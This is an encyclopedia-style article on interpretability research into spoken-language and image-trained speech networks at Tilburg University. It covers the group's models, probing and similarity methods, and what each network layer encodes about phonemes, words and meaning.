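# Interpretability of spoken-language and visually grounded neural models at Tilburg University

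## Speech models, image-trained models and the Tilburg group

Interpretability research studies which properties of the input a trained neural network encodes, where in the network it encodes them, and which parts of the input drive the output. For language, most of this research has dealt with written text. At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi have worked since the mid-2010s on networks that process recorded speech and networks that learn language together with images. With their students and partners at other Dutch universities, they study whether such networks learn to represent linguistic units such as phonemes (speech sounds that distinguish words, like /b/ and /m/ in "be" and "me"), words and sentence structure. The group has also worked extensively on checking the analysis methods themselves, many of which other researchers designed for text.

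### From sound to layers

A microphone records speech as a waveform, a series of air-pressure values. Speech networks divide this signal into frames, which last about 20 milliseconds in current models, and describe each frame with a list of numbers. The earlier Tilburg networks took as input mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact numerical description of the sound spectrum in a frame, and their rates of change. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, starts from a spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band over time. wav2vec 2.0, a model from Facebook's AI laboratory, learns its own description of the sound, using a few convolutional layers that slide small filters along the raw waveform.

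The frames then pass through a stack of layers, each of which gives every frame a new vector of activations, its representation at that layer. Most current speech models are transformers, and *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) describes what a transformer layer does. For a given frame, the layer computes a weight for every frame in the recording, transforms the vectors of all those frames and sums them in proportion to the weights. It then adds the frame's own vector and passes the total through a small network. This is called context mixing. After a few layers, the vector at one 20-millisecond position carries information from well outside those 20 milliseconds, which makes the upper layers both useful and hard to interpret.

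Before transformers, the Tilburg group mostly used recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry a memory from each frame to the next. For tasks that need one vector for the whole utterance, the network pools its frame vectors by taking either a plain average or a weighted sum with learned weights.

### Three families of speech model

A visually grounded speech model learns from photographs paired with spoken descriptions, without transcripts. Chrupała's 2021 survey, *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, traces the approach to Deb Roy's 1999 doctoral dissertation. Roy and a colleague later trained a system on what adults said while playing with infants, using 42 objects such as balls, shoes and toy dogs. The lexicon they evaluated had fewer than 20 word-object pairs, and the system relied on a phoneme recogniser already trained on transcribed speech. Little happened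 in the field for about ten years after 2005. Then, in 2015, David Harwath and James Glass released the Flickr Audio Captions corpus, which contains 8,000 photographs and 46 hours of recordings of 183 people reading 40,000 captions aloud.

The usual design since then has two branches. A network that already classifies images turns the photograph into a vector, while a speech encoder, which starts from random weights, turns the caption into a vector of the same length. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, by minimising

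ℓ = Σ₍ᵤ,ᵢ₎ [ Σᵤ′ max(0, S(u′,i) − S(u,i) + α) + Σᵢ′ max(0, S(u,i′) − S(u,i) + α) ]

where S(u,i) is the similarity between an utterance and its own image, u′ and i′ come from other pairs, and α is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and an utterance scores 0.8 with its own image. A wrong image that scores 0.5 adds nothing to the loss, since 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 is below zero. A wrong image at 0.7 adds 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to widen the gap. The objective contains no phonemes and no words, so it is informative to find either of them in the trained network.

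These networks performed modestly. On the Flickr recordings, the right photograph ranked in the top ten for 17.9% of captions in 2015 and 40.2% in 2021, according to Chrupała's survey. The measure is somewhat strict, because a caption may fit several photographs but only one counts as correct. When an analysis fails to find a linguistic property in such a network, weak training may be the reason. The speech was also often artificial. For Synthetically Spoken COCO, Chrupała and colleagues ran 616,767 written captions through Google's text-to-speech service, producing 601 hours of speech in a single voice, with no hesitations, background noise or changes of tempo. Such speech is convenient for controlled experiments but doesn't represent how people talk very well.

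Self-supervised speech models learn from untranscribed audio without images, by predicting parts of the audio that the training procedure hides. In wav2vec 2.0, the procedure hides parts of the convolutional layers' output, and the transformer has to pick the correct content for each gap from a set of candidates. HuBERT, a related model, instead predicts a category for each hidden stretch. Because the audio needs no labels, these models can learn from a great deal of it. XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, learned from 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, more than a thousand times the length of the Flickr recordings.

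Automatic speech recognition (ASR) models transcribe speech into text and come in two designs. In one, developers add an output layer to an encoder such as wav2vec 2.0 and continue the training on transcribed speech, which is called fine-tuning. The output layer uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to label each frame with a letter or a blank, and the system then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks. A run of frames labelled "l, l, blank, i, v, v, r, e" becomes *livre*, the French for "book". Researchers can compare the encoder before and after fine-tuning to see what learning to transcribe has changed.

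Whisper has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes audio in 30-second chunks, with silence added to shorter recordings. The decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the encoded audio and the text it has already produced. Whisper learned from transcribed and translated speech from the start.

Where an analyst should look for knowledge of grammar depends on the model's design. In a CTC model, any such knowledge that affects the spelling has to be in the encoder's frame vectors, because only the output layer follows them. In Whisper, the decoder can work out the grammar from the text it has already produced, and it mostly did so in the French recordings that Mohebbi and colleagues studied.

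### Probes and similarity analysis

Two methods recur in the Tilburg work. The first is the probe, also called a diagnostic classifier. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the third layer of a network separates /b/ from /m/. She runs recordings through the network, saves the third-layer vector for each frame, and labels each vector with the phoneme spoken at that moment. She then trains a simple classifier on some of these vectors to predict their labels. If the classifier also predicts the labels of the remaining vectors well, the layer holds the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

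A good score does not show that the network learned anything about phonemes. The sounds already differ in the input, and a network with random weights may preserve enough of that difference for the classifier to succeed. Researchers therefore usually run the same analysis on the untrained network as a baseline. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information to perform its task.

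Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses no classifier in its basic form. As strings of phonemes, "pad" and "pat" differ in one position out of three, while "moon" differs from both in all three. The researcher measures the distances between the network's vectors for the same words, then correlates the two sets of distances over many pairs. A high correlation means that words with similar phonemes also have similar vectors. RSA can miss a property that a probe could find, because a property that occupies a small part of the representation may hardly affect the overall distances.

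In both cases the researcher has to name the property beforehand. InterpretingDL, the Dutch research network to which the group belongs, calls such tests hypothesis-driven. It contrasts them with data-driven methods, which begin without a specific idea of what the neural network encodes.

### Why speech is harder to analyse than text

A text language model receives a word as one token or a few. In the French recordings that Mohebbi and colleagues used, a word lasted 369 milliseconds on average and covered 19 encoder frames, so a sentence of ten such words makes about 190 vectors. In a text model, a single weight for each part of the attention mechanism often shows how strongly one word attends to another. For two average words in the French recordings, there are 19 × 19, or 361, such weights. The researchers averaged them to get one score per pair of words, which is sensible but dilutes anything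 concentrated in a few frames, such as the vowel that separates the article *le* from its plural *les*.

Averaging over a word also requires knowing where the word is. Written French puts spaces between words and spoken French does not, and the finding of words in continuous speech remains an unsolved research problem, as Chrupała noted in 2023. Analysts get around it with forced alignment, in which a program matches an existing transcript to the audio and estimates when each word starts and ends. Mohebbi and colleagues used one called the Montreal Forced Aligner, and converted its times to frame numbers with

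f = ⌈ (t / 𝒯) × T ⌉

where t is the time of the boundary, 𝒯 the length of the recording, T the number of frames, and the brackets mean rounding up. Whisper always has 1,500 frames for 30 seconds. A word that starts 1.2 seconds into the recording and lasts 369 milliseconds therefore runs from frame 60 to frame 79.

Studying what a network learned without text usually requires transcripts, and many analysis methods can't be used without them. The Places Audio Captions corpus contains 400,000 spontaneous spoken descriptions in English, which are far closer to ordinary speech than captions read from a screen. But Chrupała observes in his survey that its lack of transcripts makes many kinds of analysis difficult.

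The last difficulty is that speech carries much more than words. Spoken instances of a word, unlike typed ones, are never identical. The signal also reflects who is speaking, their mood, how fast and how loudly they speak, and the room they are in. An analyst who wants to isolate phonemes or grammar has to control for all of this. If one speaker supplied most of the examples of a word, for instance, a probe could score well by detecting that speaker's voice.

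### Chrupała's case for starting from speech

Most researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, avoid these difficulties by working on text. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing*, a short position paper by Chrupała (2023), argues that this choice has drawbacks. For most of human history, people spoke but did not write. Children learn to speak in their first few years with little or no instruction, but need hundreds of hours of teaching to read and write. Many of the world's languages still have no standard written form. Chrupała uses "spoken" broadly, to include sign languages. He describes writing as a compressed derivative of speech and calls this the consensus in linguistics, though a footnote cites a dissenting view.

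To show how much NLP concentrates on text, Chrupała counted titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, from 1950 to 2022. The share containing "speech", "spoken" or "audio" was mostly under 10%, and was below 6% from 2010 on. It reached about 20% in 1989 because a single workshop, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, added 79 papers to the archive that year. Titles are a rough measure, and speech researchers have their own conferences, so the count shows a separation between two communities more than a general neglect of speech.

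Chrupała concludes that an understanding of language gained from text does not necessarily hold for speech, which is the part of his argument that matters most for interpretability. Writing drops intonation, rhythm, tempo, emotion and the speaker's identity, and it usually drops the false starts and turn-taking of real conversation. He points out that self-supervision had worked for text for decades, while its success with audio was recent and limited when he wrote. Grounding in images helps a good deal with speech, where it makes words and syllables easier to discover, but it seems unnecessary for text.

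Chrupała cites the 2021 ZeroSpeech challenge, a competition for models that learn from raw audio, where text models such as RoBERTa beat the speech models on three of the four measures, often by wide margins. This might mean that text is better than audio for learning language. Chrupała grants that audio is noisier and more variable, but adds that the three measures (word recognition, grammatical acceptability and similarity of word meaning) do not reward learning anything found only in speech. A model that had learned everything about intonation would gain very little from it. This criticism of the benchmark seems right, but it does not explain why the speech models fell so far behind on grammar.

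Chrupała expects a turn to speech to lead to more realistic models of how children learn language, fairer comparisons between children and machines, and technology for unwritten languages and spoken dialogue. He also thinks the practical barrier has fallen, because speech and text researchers now both use transformers trained on large amounts of raw data. The paper is an opinion piece, and he warns that its length left little room for nuance or supporting evidence. The fact that speech came first in human history is not by itself a reason for engineers to start with it. But experiments can test the claim that results from text may fail on speech, and the shared architecture makes it easy to try text methods on audio.

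### The researchers and their projects

Chrupała and Alishahi came to interpretability from the study of how people learn language. On her Tilburg University page, Alishahi says her main interest is computational models of human language acquisition, because such models specify a mechanism and researchers can compare their behaviour directly with that of people. In his survey, Chrupała similarly asks whether image-trained networks develop phonemes and how they segment speech into words.

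The group also has a more practical aim. Chrupała and his doctoral student Hosein Mohebbi, with six colleagues from Tilburg, Amsterdam and Nijmegen, gave a three-hour tutorial at the Interspeech conference in Rotterdam on 17 August 2025. InterpretingDL's *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025) gives its purpose as helping people understand, evaluate, debug and optimise speech models and building trust in their predictions. The two aims call for somewhat different evidence, because a theory of child learning needs a network whose training resembles a child's experience, while debugging a speech recogniser requires facts about that recogniser, however it learned.

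The tutorial also shows how the group divides its methods. One half covered probes and comparisons between representation spaces, which examine what representations contain. The other half covered ways to find which parts of the input matter. Mohebbi taught how to measure context mixing, and Gaofei Shen, also a doctoral student at Tilburg, taught feature attribution, which scores how much each piece of the input contributed to an output. Chrupała opened the afternoon with the problems of speech data. The organisers judged that speech technology had lagged behind computer vision and text processing in this kind of research.

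Alishahi and Chrupała had earlier helped to establish BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, which first met in Brussels on 1 November 2018. Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018) edited the *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*. Alishahi is listed as a co-founder on her user page at the ACL, the field's professional association. Chrupała helped to organise the first three editions, according to InDeep's *Members* page, and Mohebbi was among the organisers from 2023 to 2025. The ninth edition is scheduled for 28 October 2026 in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, 2026).

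Much of the recent speech work belongs to InDeep ("Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound"), a Dutch consortium led by Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam. The other members are Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud University in Nijmegen and VU Amsterdam. Partners outside the universities include the telecoms company KPN, Deloitte, the research organisation TNO and the music service Chordify. The Dutch research council NWO pays for most of the work through a grant of 1.9 million euros (University of Groningen, 2020, *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium*), which InterpretingDL's *InDeep* page rounds to 2 million. Besides basic research, the consortium promised applications, including explanations that users of legal and medical text mining can follow and ways to adapt speech recognition to non-standard accents.

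Because these studies share so many authors, it is easy to overstate Tilburg's role. Judging by first authors, Tilburg led the studies of image-trained speech networks by Chrupała, Alishahi and their students, Mohebbi's work on French homophones, and Shen's on syntax, lexical tone and feature attribution. Charlotte Pouw of Amsterdam led a 2024 study of sound change that the ACL Anthology also lists under Afra Alishahi, and Marianne de Heer Kloots, also of Amsterdam, led one on what speech models encode about Dutch. Martijn Bentum's studies of word stress came from Nijmegen, although InDeep lists his postdoctoral post as shared between Radboud and Tilburg. Groningen contributed to the speech studies mainly through Arianna Bisazza, who co-authored Shen's papers. Her student Gabriele Sarti, whom Chrupała co-supervised, worked on machine translation of text.

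Sarti defended his dissertation on 11 December 2025, becoming the first InDeep doctoral candidate to finish, according to the project's *Events* page. Mohebbi was still a final-year candidate at Tilburg in mid-2026, according to his website. In January of that year he was due to speak in Utrecht on "actionable" interpretability for speech models, meaning analysis that leads to practical uses. InDeep was originally due to end in mid-2026. VU Amsterdam lists it as active until 31 August 2027, but it is unclear whether that date applies to the whole consortium or only to the VU's share.

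## What a speech network trained on images encodes at each layer

The Tilburg group's first layer-by-layer study of an image-trained network used phoneme strings instead of audio. In *From phonemes to images*, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) took captions from COCO, a large collection of photographs with captions written by crowd workers. They converted the captions to phonemes with the speech synthesis program eSpeak and deleted the word boundaries. Their network processed each caption one phoneme at a time through three recurrent layers, then predicted the vector that an image classifier had computed for the photograph.

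Gelderloos and Chrupała then compared the layers by using a simple classifier to predict, from each layer's activations at a phoneme, whether a word ended there. Always answering "no" would be right 71% of the time. The classifier reached 88% with the bottom layer, 86% with the middle one and 82% with the top one. These scores are modest, since a classifier given only the current phoneme and the one before it reached 87%.

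Meaning, by contrast, was encoded more strongly at higher layers. For 3,000 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, the correlation between the ratings and the similarity of the network's vectors rose from 0.09 at the bottom layer to 0.21 and then 0.28 at the top. The correlation between vector similarity and the difference in phonemes weakened over the same layers, from −0.30 to −0.24 to −0.15. The layers also differed in how much they retained from earlier in a caption. At the bottom layer, the closest match to "A metallic bench on a path in the park" was a caption about a man on a bicycle that also ended with a path in a park. At the top layer, it was a caption about a stone park bench.

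A phoneme symbol is the same every time it occurs, which removes much of the difficulty of processing speech. The next study replaced the symbols with recorded and synthetic speech.

### The speech network and its training

Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, trained one version of their network on the Flickr captions that people had read aloud and another on Synthetically Spoken COCO. For COCO, they used the data split from *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015), which has 123,287 images, with 113,287 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Chrupała gives the same total in his later survey. The 2017 paper's figure of over 300,000 images, which Räsänen (2026) repeats in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual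 input*, is too high. It probably refers to COCO as a whole, which has more than 300,000 images according to the *Survey of Visual-Semantic Embedding Methods for Zero-Shot Image Retrieval* (2021), although researchers mostly use the 123,287 with captions.

The COCO version takes in a spoken caption as one frame every 10 milliseconds, each with 13 numbers (12 MFCCs and the energy of the sound). The Flickr version adds rates of change, for a total of 37 numbers per frame. A convolutional layer slides filters six frames long over this input, three frames at a time (two for Flickr), so a three-second caption in the COCO version shrinks from 300 frames to about 100 time steps.

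Next come the recurrent layers, five of them with 512 units each for COCO and four with 1,024 units for Flickr. They are recurrent highway layers, which update their memory in several small steps (here two) for each time step of the input. Each small step computes

s⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ ⊙ t⁽ˡ⁾ + s⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ ⊙ (1 − t⁽ˡ⁾)

where s is the memory, h is the proposed new content, t is a gate with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. If a unit holds 0.5, the proposed value is 0.9 and the gate is at 0.25, the new value is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.6. A gate close to 0 leaves the old value nearly untouched, so a unit can carry information from the start of a caption to its end. Each layer also adds its own input to its output. This makes training easier, and it gives information from lower layers a direct route upwards.

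To get a single vector for the caption, the network takes a weighted sum over all time steps of the top layer:

αₜ = exp(U tanh(W xₜ)) / Σₜ′ exp(U tanh(W xₜ′))

Attn(x) = Σₜ αₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the top layer's vector at time t, and the matrices U and W are learned in training. The weights α add up to 1, and a stretch of sound that helps identify the photograph can get a large share of the weight. The network then scales the weighted sum to length 1.

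The image side is much simpler. VGG-16, a network already trained to classify labelled photographs, produces a vector for each image. One linear map gives this vector the same number of dimensions as the caption vector, and the result is also scaled to length 1. Because VGG-16 learned from human labels, the visual categories were largely in place before the speech network's training began.

The loss is the margin loss from the previous section, with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) instead of similarity. A mismatched pair adds to the loss unless it is further apart than the matching pair by at least the margin. Chrupała and colleagues do not give their margin, but Vendrov and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for cosine distance with written captions.

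As a two-dimensional example, suppose a spoken caption about a dog has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and its photograph (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. A photograph of a horse at (1, 0) is 0.2 away from the dog caption. That is only 0.16 further than the right photograph, less than the margin of 0.2, so the horse adds 0.2 + 0.04 − 0.2 = 0.04 to the loss. A caption about a kitchen at (−0.6, 0.8) is 0.72 away from the dog photograph, so its term is negative and is set to zero. Training then changes the weights to move the dog caption towards its own photograph and away from the horse, while the kitchen term has no effect on the update.

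### Finding the right photograph

For comparison, Chrupała and colleagues trained a network on the written captions, split into words. The table gives the share of test captions whose photograph ranked first, in the top five or in the top ten, and the photograph's median rank.

| Captions | Input | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K | Human speech | 0.055 | 0.163 | 0.253 | 48 |
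| Flickr8K | Text | 0.127 | 0.364 | 0.494 | 11 |
| COCO | Synthetic speech | 0.111 | 0.310 | 0.444 | 13 |
| COCO | Text | 0.169 | 0.421 | 0.565 | 8 |

With speech as input, the correct photograph ranked in the top ten about half as often as with text on Flickr8K, and nearly four-fifths as often on COCO. Chrupała and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on COCO to its size and its cleaner, less variable speech. Because COCO had both advantages, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

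The text network matched captions to images better overall, but the speech network did better on some captions. The researchers listed the hundred COCO captions on which speech did best relative to text, and the hundred on which text did best relative to speech. They found no pattern in the captions that favoured text, but those that favoured speech contained many misspellings. For a caption about a yellow and white "birtd" in flight, the text network returned an irrelevant image while the speech network ranked the right one first. The captions that favoured speech had 28 different words that were rare in the training data, including *streeet*, *contryside* and *devise*, against 16 in the captions that favoured text. A synthesiser pronounces *streeet* more or less like *street*, whereas a network that works with whole words treats it as a separate item. Some of the advantage may therefore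 come from sub-word input in general, and a text network that processed letters might share it.

The speech network also did better than the text network on unusually long captions. For one 36-word caption, the text network ranked the correct photograph 470th, while the speech network ranked it 2nd. Chrupała and colleagues suspect that attention weights let the speech network focus on a few informative fragments. They left attention out of the text network because it had not improved the text results overall.

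### Four tests of the layers

A retrieval score measures how well the whole network works but not what each layer contributes. Chrupała and colleagues therefore averaged each layer's activations over the length of the caption and used the averages in four tests, which range from the caption's form to its meaning. They ran the same tests on the average of the raw MFCC input, which is a fairly weak baseline, and on the final caption vector, which the network compares with images. They did not test an untrained copy of the network, a check the group later recommended.

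**Utterance length.** The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict caption length from each vector, using 80% of the validation captions, and tested it on the rest. The best predictions came from the second of five layers for COCO, and from the third and fourth of four for Flickr. The final caption vector did worse than these layers, presumably because two captions of different lengths can describe the same photograph. The researchers also predicted length from the duration of the recording, which they treated as a ceiling. For synthetic speech, no layer predicted length better than duration, since the synthesiser converts text to sound at a steady pace. For human speech, some layers did. People read at different speeds, and some Flickr crowd workers had forgotten to switch off the microphone, so the researchers cut every Flickr recording off at ten seconds.

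**Word presence.** A small neural classifier received a vector for a caption and a vector for a word, and had to decide whether the caption contained the word. The word's vector was the average MFCC of a synthetic recording of it. Each caption was paired with one word it contained and one it did not, excluding very common words. Every word used as a present word for one caption was also used as an absent word for another, so learning which words are frequent did not help the classifier. The best accuracy was 0.79 for COCO, at layer 4, and 0.65 for Flickr, at layer 3, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

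The Flickr result is well above chance but not high. Part of the difference from COCO may come from the test itself, because the COCO captions and target words were both synthetic speech, while the Flickr classifier had to match a synthetic word to captions in many human voices. In his survey, Chrupała calls this way of testing for a lexicon "rather simplistic", because it checks whether the network registers a word and ignores what the word means.

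**Sentence similarity.** SICK is a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for relatedness in meaning. The sentences come from photograph and video captions, some altered to create pairs with similar or contrasting meanings. Chrupała and colleagues converted the sentences to synthetic speech, ran them through the COCO network and measured how similar each pair's two vectors were at each layer. They correlated these similarities with the human ratings, the similarities from the COCO text network, and the similarity in spelling. They calculated spelling similarity by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, dividing by length and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "the cat" and "the car" differ by one character in seven and score 0.86.

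The correlation with spelling rose over the first layers and then fell. The correlation with human ratings kept rising until layer 4, and Räsänen puts it above 0.6. It dropped at layer 5, as did the correlation with the text network. The drop surprised the researchers, who had expected meaning to be strongest in the top layer. They suspected that layer 5 had specialised in the kind of sentence found in COCO, so they repeated the comparison with the text network on COCO validation captions. The correlation on those captions rose through all five layers.

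The repeat supports their explanation but does not settle it, because it used the text network as the standard instead of human ratings, and that network had learned from the same photographs and captions. The speech and text networks agreed most at the top layer on familiar material, which does not quite show that layer 5 is the closest to human judgement.

**Homonyms.** The last test used 34 pairs of words that sound alike but differ in spelling and meaning, such as *sale* and *sail*. Each word had to occur more than 20 times in the captions, and the more common word had to make up less than 95% of the pair's occurrences. A classifier had to decide which of the two words a caption contained. Because the words sound the same, any useful information had to come from the rest of the caption. The researchers scored each layer by the proportion of errors its classifier removed, compared with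 always picking the more common word. For example, if the more common word accounts for 80% of cases, always picking it is wrong 20% of the time, so a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time removes three-quarters of the errors.

Overall, the task became easier at higher layers. Classifiers separated *sale* from *sail*, *pairs* from *pears* and *cole* from *coal* with very high accuracy. They failed completely on *peaking* and *peeking*, *mantle* and *mantel*, and *great* and *grate*. The first two of these pairs had no difference in meaning to find, because nearly every *peaking* in the captions was a misspelt *peeking* and nearly every *mantle* a misspelt *mantel*.

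This test is limited evidence about word meaning because the classifier used an average over the entire caption, so it could pick *sail* because the vector also reflected the word *boat*. The result does show that a caption's topic is easier to extract from the higher layers. To find out whether the network represents the sound of *sail* differently in each of its two senses, researchers would need to test the vectors at the word itself.

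### Why form peaks lower than meaning

The training objective explains much of the pattern. The loss depends only on how close the final caption vector is to the right photograph and to the wrong ones. Each photograph has five captions by different people, who choose different words and write sentences of different lengths, but training pulls all five towards the same point. The loss is therefore lowest when the layers just before the final vector drop the exact wording and keep what the captions share, which is mostly the visible content of the scene.

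The network can't go directly from how words sound to what they refer to, however. *Dog* sounds much like *fog*, but it goes with photographs similar to those for *puppy*, which sounds nothing like it. Some layers have to separate similar sounds before others can group words by what they refer to. The layers nearest the input naturally do the separating, although the loss doesn't reward it separately.

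Word presence was easiest to predict near the top of both networks, at layer 4 of 5 for COCO and layer 3 of 4 for Flickr, whereas caption length in the COCO network was easiest to predict at layer 2. Word presence involves both form and meaning, since a word like *dog* is part of both the wording and the scene. The network therefore plausibly benefits from keeping it through more layers than caption length.

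The change from form to meaning is also partial. In the phoneme network of 2016, the top layer still predicted word boundaries better than chance. The layers of the speech network add their input to their output, so traces of the sound can survive to the top even when they do not help reduce the loss. A separate study of the COCO network examined how much survives at the level of single phonemes.

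### Synthetic speech and natural speech

The COCO network learned from a single synthetic voice, which pronounces a word in much the same way each time. A network could learn to detect words in such speech by matching nearly fixed patterns of sound, and might not do so with real speakers. The order of the layers could then be partly a product of the synthesiser.

The 2017 study partly addresses this objection because it included length and word tests on human speech. Both tests worked, though accuracy was lower for words, and accuracy for length peaked at a later layer. But the sentence-similarity and homonym tests used only the COCO network and synthetic captions, so the objection applies most strongly to the findings about meaning.

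Two years later, Merkx, Frank and Ernestus at Radboud University in Nijmegen returned to the human recordings. In *Language learning using Speech to Image retrieval* (2019), they trained a network with three recurrent layers on the Flickr captions and raised the top-ten score from 25.3% to 37.6% using MFCC input. They then trained a classifier on each layer to predict which of 460 words, mostly nouns and verbs, occurred in a caption. They scored the classifiers by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a word in the caption gets a higher score than one that isn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

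The score was 0.54 for the input features, which the researchers passed through an untrained recurrent layer. It rose to 0.68 at layer 1 and 0.80 at layer 2, then fell to 0.75 at layer 3 and remained 0.75 for the final caption vector. A second network, whose input features came from a system trained to recognise phonemes in 11 other languages, scored higher throughout and also peaked at layer 2. In all of these networks, whether the speech was synthetic or human, word presence was easiest to predict one layer below the top. The low score for the untrained layer makes it unlikely that averaging and random weights account for the result.

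The most direct evidence on the objection in Räsänen's review chapter comes from his study with Khazar Khorrami, *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?* (2021). They trained convolutional and recurrent speech networks on synthetic and on real speech. Räsänen reports qualitatively similar results for both, with phonemes most prominent in the early layers, syllables in the middle ones and words in the deeper ones. The findings also held for recordings of adults talking to infants, which were not in the training data. The similarity is in the order in which phonemes, syllables and words become prominent across the layers. The Flickr and COCO word scores suggest that real speech is still harder to learn from.

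Natural speech provides less evidence about meaning. Khorrami and Räsänen studied networks trained on the Places captions, which people had spoken spontaneously, and found the five nearest and five most distant captions for each test caption. They measured how related the captions were with word vectors from Word2Vec, a text model, by matching each word in one caption to the most similar word in the other and averaging the scores. In a survey, Chrupała interprets the results as a sign that such networks learn a substantial amount of the kind of meaning that Word2Vec captures. This partly answers the objection, but the test used automatic scores instead of human ratings. It also used only the final caption vectors, so it does not show that meaning builds up layer by layer in natural speech as it did in the COCO network. In 2021, Chrupała also considered it unclear how far the semantic content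 of these networks was specific to their task.

Later work with human voices found limits that have little to do with the synthesiser. *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech* (2022) describes another network trained on the Flickr recordings. According to Räsänen's account, the network recognised isolated nouns even though it had learned only from whole captions, and it distinguished singular from plural. It did not learn verbs well, probably because still photographs show actions poorly.

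The Flickr recordings are an easy form of natural speech. Crowd workers read the captions aloud without seeing the photographs, and the corpus's creators discarded any recording in which a speech recogniser missed more than 40% of the words. Räsänen adds that infants hear much of their speech in considerable noise, and that far less of it describes what they can see. Such conditions can change results. He cites a self-supervised model, trained only on audio, that distinguished the sounds of its training language better than those of a foreign language after learning from audiobooks. The same kind of model did not show that advantage when trained on recordings made in children's homes, and it regained only part of it after the researchers added aids such as separating speech from other sounds.

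## Phoneme tests on the image-trained speech network

Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi's tests on the COCO network separated form from meaning only roughly. Caption length, spelling and word presence all involve form, but none shows whether the network distinguishes individual speech sounds. In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017), which won the best paper award at CoNLL that year, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała looked for phonemes at each layer of the same trained network.

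The /d/ in /di/ differs acoustically from the /d/ in /du/ because the mouth is already moving towards the vowel during the consonant, an effect called coarticulation. In a 1967 experiment, listeners easily noticed the difference between the two consonants alone, but heard the same /d/ in the complete syllables. Listeners also divide continuous differences into categories. The syllables /ba/ and /pa/ differ in voice onset time, the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. People hear a delay under 25 milliseconds as /b/ and a longer one as /p/, with no uncertain zone between them. Infants a few months old react to a change in the delay that crosses this boundary, but not to one that stays on the same side.

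A network that represents phonemes should show invariance, meaning that it should give similar vectors to /d/ before different vowels, even though the sounds differ. Alishahi and colleagues chose the COCO network partly because earlier work had given them a rough idea of what its layers encode, and partly because it had been trained on clean synthetic speech, which suited it to tests with synthetic syllables.

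### Predicting phonemes from the activations

For the decoding experiment, the researchers took 5,000 captions from the validation set. They used the forced-alignment program Gentle to find the start and end of each phoneme, and removed the few captions on which it failed. They averaged the MFCCs and the activations of each layer over the duration of each phoneme. The layers have one time step every 30 milliseconds, so a phoneme lasting 90 milliseconds covers nine MFCC frames but only about three steps in the layers.

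The inventory had 40 phonemes. There were 16 vowels, 9 fricatives (such as /f/ and /s/), 6 plosives (/p/, /b/, /t/, /d/, /k/ and /g/), 4 approximants (such as /l/ and /w/), 3 nasals (such as /m/) and 2 affricates, the consonants at the start of *chip* and *jam*. A logistic regression had to pick the right one. It computes

P(k | x) = exp(wₖ · x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where x is the averaged vector, k is a phoneme, and w and b are the weights and offsets that the classifier learns. A penalty discourages large weights. The researchers trained a separate classifier for the MFCCs and for each layer on two-thirds of the data and counted its errors on the remaining third.

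Always answering with the most common phoneme would be wrong 89% of the time. The MFCCs did much better than that, but both they and the convolutional layer were poor compared with the recurrent layers. Errors were lowest at recurrent layers 1 and 2 and increased in the layers above, although layer 5 still held substantial information about phonemes. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała plot these error rates on a scale marked from 30% to 50% in the slides for their talk, *Encoding of Phonology in an RNN model of Grounded Speech*.

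The improvement over the MFCCs has more than one possible cause. An MFCC vector has 13 numbers and a recurrent layer has 512, which gives a linear classifier many more ways to separate the phonemes. The recurrent layers' activations also depend on earlier sounds. When the network reaches the /n/ of *man*, its activations still reflect the /m/ and the vowel, and the word is common in COCO captions. A classifier could therefore predict some phonemes mostly from the earlier part of the word.

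### The ABX test

In *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task* (2013), Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues proposed a test that needs no trained classifier. They argued that a powerful classifier may compensate for defects in the features it is supposed to evaluate, and that training one requires labelled data, which many languages lack. Their test compares distances between three stimuli, A, B and X.

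Alishahi and colleagues used the version called Phoneme across Context. Suppose A is *be* (/bi/), B is *me* (/mi/) and X is *my* (/maɪ/). *Me* and *my* share their consonant, while *be* and *my* have no phoneme in common. The correct answer is therefore that X is closer to B. For each triple, the researchers computed

sign(dist(A, X) − dist(B, X))

where dist is the Euclidean distance between two syllables' vectors. If *be* is 5 units from *my* and *me* is 4 units from it, the result is positive and the representation passes. Guessing would be right half the time.

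The triples came from a list of all consonant-vowel syllables that occur in American English. The researchers left out syllables they could not spell unambiguously for the speech synthesiser, such as /baʊ/, and formed all 34,288 possible triples from the rest.

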